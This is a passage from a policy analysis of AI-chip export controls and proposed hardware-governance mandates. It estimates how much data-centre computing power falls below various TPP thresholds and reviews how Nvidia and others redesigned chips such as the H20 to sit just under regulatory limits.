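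Manufacturers also sell the same die at several speeds, usually by switching off part of it in the slower versions. The fastest version could need tamper-resistant hardware while a slower one needed only location checks. Since both come from the same design, the slower chip would probably contain the extra circuits anyway, and its buyer would pay for part of them. Graduated requirements can spare buyers of weaker chips the cost of software and paperwork, but can spare them the cost of new circuits only if those chips use a different die.

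## How much AI computing power sits below each line

The choice between a low line and a high one depends partly on how much computing power lies between them. No company or agency publishes sales by TPP. The best substitute is *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI that estimates how many accelerators the main designers have shipped each quarter since 2022. Based on these estimates and each chip's TPP, about 27% of the data-centre chips shipped by September 2025 had a TPP below 4,800, and they supplied about 6% of the total TPP.

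### From revenue to TPP

Few designers disclose how many chips they ship, so Epoch AI usually estimates the number by dividing revenue by price. Nvidia reports its data-centre computing revenue every quarter, and its executives say roughly how much came from each generation. In spring 2025, for example, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, the chip it designed for China. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the average price that year at about $11,400, which gives around 400,000 chips.

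Epoch AI uses different methods for other designers. Google buys its TPUs from the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's revenue from custom AI chips and estimates a price from production costs and profit margins. Amazon said in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines the estimates of outside analysts.

The database gives computing power in H100-equivalents, which are a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed divided by the H100's. Multiplying by the H100's TPP of about 15,830 converts them to TPP. Google's TPU v6e, for instance, counts as 0.928 of an H100, so its TPP is about 14,690.

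Three older chips (the TPU v4i, the TPU v4 and AMD's MI250X) run 8-bit operations no faster than 16-bit ones. Their TPP is therefore twice as high when calculated from 16-bit speed as from 8-bit speed, and the table uses the higher figure. The table also lists Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a TPP of 40,000, because most customers buy them in rack systems that run each chip about 10% faster than a stand-alone B200.

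The unit counts add up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates from January 2022 to September 2025, with three adjustments:

- Trainium2 follows the revised estimate of 300,000 chips in 2024 and 450,000 in the first half of 2025, plus half of the 650,000 for the second half.
- Trainium1 and Inferentia, Amazon's older chips, are at 600,000, the midpoint of a range from 200,000 to 1 million.
- The Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, is at its 2024 sales of 25,000 plus three-quarters of its 2025 sales of 110,000.

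| Chip | TPP | Units (millions) | Total TPP (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v4i | 2,210 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 1.50 | 3.5 |
| Amazon Trainium1, Inferentia | 3,040 | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| Google TPU v5e | 3,150 | 2.36 | 7.4 |
| Google TPU v4 | 4,400 | 0.26 | 1.2 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 4,493 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| Nvidia A100, A800 | 4,990 | 1.02 | 5.1 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 5,120 | 0.55 | 2.8 |
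| AMD MI250X | 6,130 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Google TPU v5p | 7,340 | 0.66 | 4.9 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 10,670 | 1.08 | 11.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,500 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| Google TPU v6e | 14,690 | 2.01 | 29.5 |
| AMD MI300A | 15,690 | 0.11 | 1.8 |
| Nvidia H100, H200, H800 | 15,830 | 4.40 | 69.6 |
| AMD MI300X, MI325X | 20,920 | 0.58 | 12.2 |
| Google TPU v7 | 36,900 | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| AMD MI350X, MI355X | 37,700 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
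| Nvidia Blackwell (B200, B300) | 40,000 | 2.26 | 90.5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 140,000 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **18.2** | **253** |

(The A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and H100 for China.)

The total of 253 billion equals about 16 million H100s. Chips below a TPP of 2,400 add up to 3.6 billion, or 1.4% of the total. Those from 2,400 up to 4,800 add another 10.9 billion, which brings the share below 4,800 to 5.7%. Chips from 4,800 up to 21,000 account for 144 billion, or 57%, and those above 21,000 account for the remaining 94 billion, or 37%.

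Nothing in the table falls below 1,600, but only because Epoch AI doesn't count the small data-centre chips at that level, such as Nvidia's T4.

### Why chips and computing power give different pictures

One Blackwell chip has as much TPP as 17 H20s. If a chip designer sold 17 H20s and one Blackwell, 94% of its chips but only half of its computing power would fall below 4,800 TPP. The number of chips shows how many devices would need a governance feature, and their total TPP shows how much computing power the feature would cover.

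The gap between the two has changed as designers replaced their older chips:

| Shipped in | Chips below 2,400 | TPP below 2,400 | Chips below 4,800 | TPP below 4,800 | Chips below 21,000 | TPP below 21,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (Nvidia and Google only) | 0.4% | 0.1% | 43% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| 2024 | 12% | 3% | 39% | 11% | 97% | 90% |
| January–September 2025 | 7% | 0.9% | 10% | 1.3% | 70% | 41% |
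| Whole period since 2022 | 8% | 1.4% | 27% | 6% | 87% | 63% |

The 2024 figures for chips below 4,800 TPP are high because Google was still buying the TPU v5e, a small chip meant mainly for inference, and Nvidia was selling the H20 in China. Google then moved to the v6e, which has more than four times the TPP, and H20 sales collapsed after the United States restricted them in April 2025.

A cutoff of 21,000 would have covered none of the computing power added in 2023 and 59% of what was added in the first nine months of 2025. The share rose because Nvidia's customers moved from the H100 to Blackwell.

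Google's purchases show that the number of chips can be a poor guide to their computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped Google about 780,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2025, equal to 800,000 H100s, and about 800,000 TPUs a year later, equal to 2 million H100s. The average TPP of these chips rose from about 16,000 to nearly 40,000.

Later generations will move the average further. A full cluster of Google's TPU 8t has 9,600 chips and performs 121 million trillion 4-bit operations per second, according to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*. That works out to a TPP of about 50,000 per chip. Nvidia only recently began shipping Rubin, and Epoch AI found no revenue from it in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

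By a rough projection, chips with a TPP below 4,800 probably make up 2 to 3% of AI computing power now, a year after the table ends. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* shows that Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei together shipped the equivalent of 4.5 million H100s in the fourth quarter of 2025. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the five companies would have shipped another 22 million H100-equivalents from January to September 2026, bringing the total since 2022 to about 42 million. Cambricon planned to make up to 300,000 of its Siyuan 590 and a newer chip in 2026. Even if all of them were 590s, they would add only 1.3 billion to the TPP below 4,800.

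### How far the estimates could be wrong

Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. For the TPU v5e in the first quarter of 2024, the interval is 307,000 to 548,000 chips. Errors of that size would make little difference here, because even if companies had shipped twice as many of every chip below 4,800 TPP, those chips would still supply only 11% of the total TPP.

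The division at 21,000 is less certain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million for the same period. Using Huang's figures would raise the share above 21,000 from 37% to about 42%.

Some estimates have also changed by more than their stated margins. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its Trainium2 count from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon's disclosure. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of Google's computing power by 36% after changing its assumptions about which TPUs Google was buying. Neither revision changes the share below 4,800 much, because Trainium2 and the newer TPUs are all well above that line.

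For chips close to a line, a small disagreement about specifications can move the whole product to the other side. Published speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 4,480 to 6,400. The Siyuan 590 has a TPP of 4,493 in one analyst's report, but a slide attributed to Cambricon's co-founder implies 5,520. Counting the 910B as below 4,800 would raise that tier's share from 5.7% to 6.9%.

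The B300's TPP depends on which operations are used to calculate it. It is 40,000 in 8-bit operations but about 60,000 in 4-bit operations, and BIS would use the 4-bit figure because it takes the highest result. That figure would add about 15 billion to the top tier and slightly reduce the share below 4,800.

### Gaming cards, PCs and phones

Epoch AI doesn't count consumer devices. It considers Nvidia's gaming, workstation and car chips much less important than its data-centre chips, partly because close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue has come from data centres in recent years.

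But revenue understates how much arithmetic gaming cards can do. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5060 launched at $299 with a TPP of about 1,230, which is about 4 TPP per dollar. An H100 at $25,000 provides about 0.6 TPP per dollar. Buyers pay far more for the H100's arithmetic because it comes with much more memory and fast links to other chips.

Nobody publishes consumer sales by TPP either, so the next table uses round assumptions about yearly sales and average performance. It gives only an idea of scale.

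| Device | Assumed sales per year | Assumed average TPP | Total TPP per year (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop gaming cards | 30 million | 1,500 | 45 |
| PCs with an AI processor | 50 million | 320 | 16 |
| Smartphones | 1.2 billion | 100 | 120 |

These devices would add 181 billion TPP a year, more than twice the 81 billion of all data-centre chips shipped in 2024. Phones make up most of that total, even though each has less than a hundredth of an H100's TPP. But phones run on batteries and their owners are scattered around the world, so the total matters very little for training a large model.

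Gaming cards matter more, because a buyer can put thousands of them in one building. Nearly all of them are below 4,800. Adding them to the 2024 shipments would raise the share of TPP below that line from 11% to around 40%. For the first nine months of 2025, when data-centre sales were much higher, the share would rise from 1% to about 20%. So the share below 4,800 is small only if a law can safely leave out gaming cards. That depends on how well the cards can be pooled and whether sellers would notice bulk purchases.

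### Chips missing from the count

Epoch AI leaves out several products that would fall in the lower tiers, including Nvidia's L40, a data-centre chip with a TPP of about 2,900. An analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. At $8,000 each, that would be about 300,000 chips with a total TPP of 0.9 billion.

Meta's own AI chips are another gap. The company said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of them, and Epoch AI believes most were older models with a small fraction of the H100's computing power. Because Meta makes these chips for its own use, no sales figures exist. If Meta had deployed 500,000 chips with a TPP of 2,800 each, they would add 1.4 billion TPP.

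Epoch AI thinks the AI chip families it omits probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power in total. Even if they made up the full 10% and all fell below 4,800, that tier's share would rise only to about 15%.

Chinese output is harder to check. For 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. Epoch AI suspects the lower figure counts only chips made entirely within China. Chinese companies may also be storing components. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on memory chips, the share of high-bandwidth memory going to buyers Epoch can't identify rose to about 38% in late 2024, which fits reports of Chinese stockpiling. Chips made with that memory might not appear in any sales estimate for years. Most would probably be above 4,800, since Huawei's two main models are. An American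 law would not put governance features on them.

The share of computing power below each cutoff also differs between countries. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The H20 and the Siyuan 590, which were sold almost entirely in China, have a total TPP of about 4 billion, roughly a sixth of the computing power there. A cutoff of 4,800 therefore leaves out a considerably larger share of computing power in China than the 6% it leaves out worldwide.

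### Where moving the line matters

The next table uses the same shipments to show what a law would cover at different cutoffs if it applied to every data-centre chip in every country and ignored performance density.

| Cutoff (TPP) | Chips covered | TPP covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 100% | 100% |
| 2,400 | 92% | 99% |
| 4,800 | 73% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 61% | 89% |
| 14,000 | 52% | 82% |
| 16,000 | 16% | 42% |
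| 21,000 | 13% | 37% |

The share of computing power covered falls slowly as the cutoff rises to 14,000 TPP, then drops by half between 14,000 and 16,000. The H100, H200 and TPU v6e all lie in that narrow range and together account for almost 40% of total TPP. By comparison, raising the cutoff from 4,800 to 10,000 would exempt about 5% of the total.

Lowering the cutoff from 4,800 to 1,600 would add 4.9 million chips, more than a quarter of all those shipped, but less than 6% of the computing power. About half of that added power is in the TPU v5e and another quarter is in the H20. Google has kept the v5e in its own data centres, so a law that applied only to exports would cover a v5e only if Google sent it abroad. For chips shipped in 2025, the same change would have added 1.3% of the computing power. The case for a cutoff below 4,800 therefore rests mainly on the H20 and other chips for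 China, on gaming cards, and on weak chips that companies might make to avoid the requirement.

Raising the cutoff from 4,800 to 21,000 would have a much larger effect, exempting about 11 million chips that account for 57% of the total TPP.

A law with that cutoff would not cover 40% of the computing power in chips shipped in the first nine months of 2025. That share shrinks with each new generation, but the H100s and H200s already installed would stay outside the law for as long as they keep working.

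Small changes near 21,000 also matter, because a cutoff of 20,000 would cover three chips that a cutoff of 21,000 would miss. Two are AMD's MI300X and MI325X, which each have a TPP of about 20,920 and together account for nearly 5% of the total TPP. The third is Amazon's Trainium3, which reached customers in December 2025 and performs about 2,520 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 20,200.

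## Chips redesigned to fall just under the line

Sales figures cover chips that companies designed under past rules, but a new cutoff could change what they design next, as US export controls already have. Since 2022, Nvidia has made at least eight just-below chips (chips designed to fall slightly under a cutoff) for China.

### Slower links

Under the first version of 3A090, from October 2022, a chip needed a licence only if it had both a TPP of 4,800 or more and interconnect bandwidth of 600 GB/s or more. A designer could therefore avoid the licence requirement by lowering either figure below its threshold. Getting the H100 under the TPP limit would have meant cutting its arithmetic performance by 70%, whereas slowing its links to other chips reduced its performance much less.

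Nvidia announced the A800 a month after the rule. It had the A100's full TPP of 4,992, but its links ran at 400 GB/s instead of 600. The H800 followed in 2023 with the H100's full TPP but slower links than the H100's 900 GB/s. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls from a Washington think tank, gives the H800's link speed as 300 GB/s, while DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on H800s, gives 400. Nvidia also reduced the H800's 64-bit arithmetic performance, which AI developers rarely need.

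Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the silicon in both products as basically identical to the originals, so Nvidia didn't have to design a new die. Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of the two products to China, according to Patel and colleagues.

Biren, a Chinese chip designer, made a similar cut. Its BR100 had a TPP of about 16,400, slightly more than the H100's. US rules applied to the chip because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured it using American technology. In late 2022 the Financial Times reported that Biren was slowing the chip to avoid the controls. The chip's published interconnect bandwidth fell by 10%, from 640 GB/s to 576 GB/s, which put it under the limit without changing its TPP.

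The slower links reduced the chips' usefulness by less than the drop in link speed, because each chip did as much arithmetic as before and developers could partly design around the links, as DeepSeek did. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later wrote that some chips outside the 2022 rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". CSIS also points out that a manufacturer could stay under the interconnect limit by selling chips with adjustable links, which the buyer could speed up after the sale.

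### Why density replaced interconnect

BIS dropped the interconnect test in October 2023 and added a performance density threshold. Dropping the test was enough to cover the A800 and H800, because both chips had a TPP above 4,800. Officials, however, said the density threshold would capture them, according to Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication.

The 2023 rule's density threshold also covers powerful chips that have been split into smaller ones. Suppose a company divided the H100's design into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,960, and the 2022 rule would have let all four go to China, however fast their links. Dividing a chip reduces its TPP and area by the same proportion, so each quarter would still have the H100's density of about 19. The 2023 rule requires a licence for a data-centre chip that dense once its TPP reaches 1,600.

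This protection fails if the pieces are small enough. Dividing the H100 into ten would give chips with a TPP of 1,583 each, and BIS would control none of them if Nvidia sold them on separate boards.

BIS seems to have set the strictest density threshold, 5.92, with the A100 in mind. *All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans 2023), a Rhodium Group note, points out that this is just below the A100's density of 6.04. A data-centre chip with the A100's density is therefore covered even if it has only a third of the A100's TPP.

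Using more silicon to lower a chip's density is expensive, partly because a single manufacturing defect can ruin a whole die. Goujon and Kleinhans give a rough example with 20 random defects on a wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts its dies. A wafer holds about 600 dies the size of an iPhone processor, of which 580 would work, but only 66 the size of the A100, of which 46 would work.

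But the extra silicon doesn't have to do anything. If a designer switches off part of a die, the chip's TPP falls while its area stays the same, so its performance density falls too.

### The H20, L20 and L2

A week after the 2023 rule, Patel and colleagues predicted that Nvidia could not make another chip for China, even with a completely new design. Goujon and Kleinhans read the rule as a warning to chip companies not to bother trying. By mid-November the specifications of three new Nvidia chips had leaked. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* includes the specifications and lists December 2023 as the start of production.

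The rule lets a data-centre chip avoid 3A090 if it uses enough silicon, and the amount needed rises in steps:

- below a TPP of 1,600, a die of any size will do;
- from 1,600 up to 2,400, the density must be under 3.2, which takes more than 500 to 750 square millimetres;
- from 2,400 up to 4,800, the density must be under 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 to 3,000 square millimetres.

Standard chipmaking equipment can print a die of at most about 850 square millimetres. A single-die chip therefore has to stay below 2,400.

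Each of the three chips comes close to the highest TPP allowed without a licence for a die of its size. The H20 uses the H100's die of 814 square millimetres, for which the TPP must stay under 2,400, and its TPP is 2,368. That gives it a density of 2.9 and about 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance. The L20's die is about 609 square millimetres, so the density limit of 3.2 allows a TPP of up to about 1,950. Nvidia set it at 1,912, for a density of 3.13. The L2 has a die of 294 square millimetres and a density of 5.2. At that density it would need a licence if its TPP reached 1,600, and Nvidia set it at 1,544.

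Patel and colleagues correctly predicted that the rule would push Nvidia back to roughly the density of its 2017 V100, which was 2.5, but they were wrong that this would keep Nvidia from making a chip Chinese companies wanted. Because BIS no longer limited interconnect bandwidth, the H20 could have the full 900 GB/s, which Nvidia had reduced on the H800. It could also read its memory at 4,000 GB/s, faster than the H100, so it was useful for inference despite its low TPP.

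Nvidia made the H20 by switching off most of an existing chip, but Epoch AI's estimates of sales and price imply that the company had earned roughly $17 billion from it by September 2025.

### Gaming cards and memory bandwidth

The 2023 rule also covered the GeForce RTX 4090, then Nvidia's top gaming card, because its TPP of 5,280 was above the cutoff of 4,800. At the end of 2023 Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090D for China, with 11% fewer active cores and a TPP of about 4,710. Nvidia said the new card was about 5% slower in games than the 4090.

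The next-generation RTX 5090D, from January 2025, lost even less gaming performance because it kept all of the RTX 5090's graphics cores. Nvidia limited only its AI arithmetic, cutting TPP by 29% to 4,750.

After BIS restricted chips with high memory bandwidth in April 2025, Nvidia designed a chip to stay under that limit too. The RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation and server card for China, has a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, just below the 1,400 GB/s at which it would have needed a licence. It sold poorly, and China's internet regulator told large companies to stop buying it.

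| Chip | Strongest related chip or earlier version | Limit | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | A100 | Interconnect, 600 GB/s | 600 | 400 |
| Biren BR100 (2022) | The same chip | Interconnect, 600 GB/s | 640 | 576 |
| H800 (2023) | H100 | Interconnect, 600 GB/s | 900 | 300 or 400 |
| H20 (2023) | H100 | TPP, 2,400 | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| L20 (2023) | L40 | Density, 3.2 | 4.76 | 3.13 |
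| L2 (2023) | L4 | TPP, 1,600 | 1,936 | 1,544 |
| RTX 4090D (2023) | RTX 4090 | TPP, 4,800 | 5,280 | 4,710 |
| RTX 5090D (2025) | RTX 5090 | TPP, 4,800 | 6,700 | 4,750 |
| RTX Pro 6000D (2025) | RTX Pro 6000 | Memory bandwidth, 1,400 GB/s | 1,792 | 1,398 |

People disagree about whether these redesigns are evasion. Industry analyst Patrick Moorhead, quoted in Tom's Hardware, called the suggestion that Nvidia was trying to skirt the rules "laughable", since its new chips matched the published limits. But Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cutoff in a way that still enabled AI work, she would control it "the very next day".

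Moorhead has the better legal argument, because a published limit defines what companies may sell. But the limit has failed if a chip below it can do the work the government wanted to prevent, even if every company complied.

### Letters and conditions on sales

BIS can also restrict a particular chip without changing the general rule, by writing to the company to say that the chip now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once. BIS sent such letters to Nvidia and AMD in August 2022, six weeks before the first 3A090 rule. In October 2023, it used another letter to bring forward the new limits for Nvidia's data-centre chips by more than three weeks.

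BIS can restrict a chip quickly by letter, but the H20 shows that it may be slow to decide to do so. It sent the H20 letter in April 2025, 16 months after Raimondo promised to act on redesigned chips the next day. Nvidia then took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 inventory and parts it could no longer use. A company considering a chip just below the cutoff has to allow for that risk, but the H20 earned Nvidia far more than the charge.

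Controlling a chip by letter also fits poorly with a feature mandate that refers to control-list codes. The H20 letter imposed a licence requirement without putting the chip in 3A090. The Chip Security Act would therefore not cover the H20 by its code, even though the government had decided that its exports needed watching.

In October 2023, BIS put Biren on the Entity List, along with Moore Threads, another Chinese chip designer. TSMC and other foreign factories then needed a licence to make chips for either company, whatever the chips' TPP.

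The January 2026 policy on exports to China also makes designing a chip specially for China less attractive. The Bureau of Industry and Security offers case-by-case review only for chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the policy, so a new chip designed for China with a TPP of 20,900 would not qualify. Even without that condition, the policy limits exports to China to half of a product's American sales, so a company could not export a chip that had no American sales.

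### The presumption for factories

A designer can also build a chip above the line and lie about it. This is harder for BIS to detect when one company designs the chip, a second manufactures it and a third packages it.

In 2023 BIS told factories to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could reach the values in 3A090. It also described how a customer could avoid the warning by ordering a die with slightly fewer than 50 billion transistors, then paying a packaging company to build it into a product above the line.

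The January 2025 presumption therefore reversed the burden of proof. It applies to any logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or with non-planar transistors, and a factory can overcome it in three ways:

- the designer is on an approved list, which began with 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, or it is an "authorised" designer from Taiwan or certain other countries and agrees to extra reporting;
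- the factory packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and confirms that the product has fewer than 30 billion transistors;
- an approved packaging company confirms the same.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

Some capable chips fit under the transistor limit. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a version scaled down to 30 billion would have a TPP of about 5,900. BIS's method would allow only a somewhat smaller chip, because it counts the transistors that a manufacturing process could fit on the die, not the number the designer used. That chip's TPP would still probably be well above 1,600, and its performance density high enough to put it under the strictest part of 3A090. A dishonest designer could therefore pass the transistor test with a chip that needs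 a licence.

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security made the presumption harder to overcome by removing both transistor-count options for designers that are based in certain countries or have a parent company there. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, published in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, lists these countries as China, Russia and other countries of concern, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in South-East Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces below the transistor limit. Smaller designers without approved status had used these options most. Honest designers in the listed countries must now qualify as approved or authorised, or the factories that make their chips need a licence.

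None of this would have stopped the H20. Nvidia is an approved designer, and it reported the H20's specifications correctly. The presumption protects a cutoff from false figures, but a designer can still build a chip to fall just under the cutoff and report its specifications accurately.

### Equivalence wording

The "functionally equivalent" wording in the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act could cover chips that fall just below the cutoff but weren't designed to evade it. Earlier Nvidia chips give an idea of how the Commerce Department might apply that wording.

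The A800 would have been an easy case under the 2022 limits, since it differed from the A100 only in its interconnect. The L2 is also fairly easy, because it has 80% of the L4's TPP and the same memory bandwidth. The H20 is much harder because it is a poor substitute for the H100 in training but a good one for some kinds of inference, so the answer depends on which function Commerce considers. The RTX 4090D does almost the same work as the RTX 4090, but the Act excludes gaming cards anyway.

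Vague wording may still discourage redesigns, because a company can't be sure that a small cut will be enough. But it would also force a designer whose new chip happened to have a TPP of 4,500 to ask Commerce whether it was too similar to a chip at 4,800. Commerce could reduce the problem by publishing a margin, for example by presuming that data-centre chips within 10% of a limit are equivalent. Companies would then know again which chips were covered, but they could also design chips to fall just under the new line.

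### Whether designers would avoid a feature

All of these redesigns were responses to export controls. Avoiding a feature mandate would save a company only the cost of the feature, so the incentive to redesign should be weaker.

By the IAPS estimates, the new firmware and servers for location checks, for example, might cost $3.5 million to $13.5 million in the first year. Spread over a million chips, that is about $4 to $14 each. Suppose a company sells a chip like the A100, with a TPP of 4,992 and a price of $10,000, and the mandate starts at 4,800. The company would have to cut the chip's performance by about 4% to get under the line. If the price fell by the same proportion, the company would lose around $390 per chip to save at most $14. On cost alone, the cut would make sense only for a chip within about 0.1% of the line.

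The calculation changes if buyers dislike the feature. If customers would pay 5% more for a chip that did not report its location, cutting this chip's performance by 4% would be profitable. Some governments might pay such a premium because they distrust American monitoring, and a developer trying to hide a large cluster might too. There is no good evidence of how large the premium would be.

Designers might also redesign a chip to fall under the line if their customers hardly use the performance it would lose. The RTX 5090D lost 29% of its TPP while keeping every graphics core. If a mandate covered gaming cards above 4,800 TPP, Nvidia could limit its cards the same way worldwide, and most gamers would probably prefer that to being tracked. Likewise, an inference chip can lose a lot of arithmetic performance and remain useful if it keeps its memory bandwidth.

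The best evidence of how a company responds to a lighter duty comes from the RTX 4090. Under the 2023 rule, Nvidia could have used the NAC notice procedure to try to sell the chip to China. It instead brought out the RTX 4090D, with 11% less TPP. This suggests that companies will redesign chips to avoid uncertainty as well as expense. But BIS could have responded to a notice by requiring a licence and then refusing it, so Nvidia risked losing the sale. A location check that could never block a sale would give Nvidia less reason to redesign.

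Requiring new circuits might cost more than requiring software, but Nvidia's kind of redesign would avoid little of that cost. All eight Nvidia chips in the table use the same die as a more powerful product, so they would contain the circuit anyway. Leaving it out would require a separate die, which by common estimates can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to design for the most advanced manufacturing processes. That would make sense only if the product had very large sales or the circuit took up a lot of space.

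These calculations assume that the feature line is separate from the licensing line. If a law uses the 3A090 licensing line for features, as the Chip Security Act does, companies still have the export incentive to design chips below it. Nvidia would still make a chip like the H20 to sell to Chinese customers, and that chip would be exempt from the feature mandate even if the feature cost nothing. A separate, lower line for features would cover such chips, since a company would gain little by reducing their performance again. A line at a TPP of 1,600, for example, would cover the H20 and L20 but not the L2.

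Lawmakers could also cover any data-centre chip that uses the same die as a chip above the line, whatever its own TPP. That would include the L2 as well as the H20 and L20, without requiring Commerce to judge what counts as equivalent. The rule would not work against a company like Biren, which slowed the BR100 itself and had no faster version on sale.

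## Whether inference chips such as the H20 should be covered

The H20 does arithmetic more slowly than the H100 but has faster memory. A mandate based on TPP, which measures only arithmetic performance, could therefore leave out a chip that runs large models well.

### Why TPP understates some chips

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the prompt, many tokens at a time. The chip reads each parameter from memory once and uses it for all of those tokens, so its speed depends mostly on how fast it can do arithmetic, as in training. The model then writes its reply one token at a time. Memory bandwidth becomes the limit in this stage, because the chip has to read the parameters again for each token and, for a single user, does only two operations with each parameter.

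DeepSeek's V3 model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. If each parameter takes up one byte, the chip reads 37 gigabytes per token. The H20 reads 4,000 GB/s, according to Tom's Hardware, and the H100 reads 3,350 GB/s, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. The most that each could write for one user is:

H20: 4,000 ÷ 37 ≈ 108 tokens per second

H100: 3,350 ÷ 37 ≈ 91 tokens per second

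(The whole model needs several chips, so these figures are useful mainly for comparing the two.)

By this measure the H20 is 19% faster than the H100, although it has only 15% of the H100's TPP. When the H20's specifications leaked, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. They almost certainly meant the H20, since the other two new chips have much slower memory.

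The H20 is much slower than the H100 at processing prompts. A 10,000-token prompt to the same model requires about 740 trillion operations, which take at least 2.5 seconds on an H20 and 0.4 seconds on an H100.

### Serving many users at once

Companies usually batch requests from many users, so that the chip reads each parameter once and uses it to write a token for everyone in the batch. Each extra user adds arithmetic but hardly any reading, so adding users barely slows the chip until its arithmetic circuits are fully busy. The H20 can do 74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Each user needs two operations per byte, so the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit with 37 users. The H100 reaches its limit with about 295.

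| Users in the batch | H20, total tokens per second | H100, total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 91 |
| 10 | 1,080 | 905 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 3,620 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 9,050 |
| 300 | 4,000 | 26,700 |

These upper limits favour the H100 at large batch sizes for two reasons. For every token, the chip must also reread a stored record of each user's text, which it cannot share between users. And in a model like V3, different users need different groups of parameters, so a larger batch means reading more parameters. Both mean that memory speed still limits the chip at batch sizes where the table's figures are based on arithmetic speed alone.

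In real use, the H20's speed relative to the H800 falls between what TPP and memory bandwidth would predict. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that a server with eight H800s, which have the H100's arithmetic performance, generated about 14,800 tokens per second. Engineers at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, later got about 5,700 from eight H20s running a DeepSeek model of the same size. The H20 was therefore about 39% as fast as the H800, though the two companies used different settings. The H20 has 15% of the H800's TPP but more memory bandwidth.

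The H20 also has more memory than the H100, 96 gigabytes to 80. At one byte per parameter, all of V3 fits on eight H20s but not on eight H100s. A company with both kinds of chip can process prompts on the H100s and write replies on the H20s, so the H20's weak arithmetic matters less.

### The H20 since April 2025

After BIS began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia (2025) reported that it could not ship $2.5 billion of the chips that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next. Officials cited the chip's memory and interconnect bandwidth and its possible use in supercomputers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*. They also restricted AMD's MI308.

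Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia readies cut-down HGX H20 GPU for China* relays a Reuters report that Nvidia planned another redesign, with less memory, by July. But the administration reversed its policy that month, as *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes. In August it began licensing sales to some Chinese customers. Officials said they expected the government to get 15% or more of the revenue, but they never published a rule to require it.

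The licences led to few sales. Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under the August licences, just over 1% of its H20 sales in the last quarter before the restriction.

In 2026 the focus moved to the H200. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first ones reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the $2.4 billion Nvidia made in China in its latest quarter came from licensed sales of its Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and the H200. Most of that money probably came from H200s. On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive,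 said the company's forecasts included no more such sales.

The H20 may never sell in large numbers again, so a rule that covered it would matter mainly for later chips that also combine low computing power with fast memory.

### The bandwidth limits

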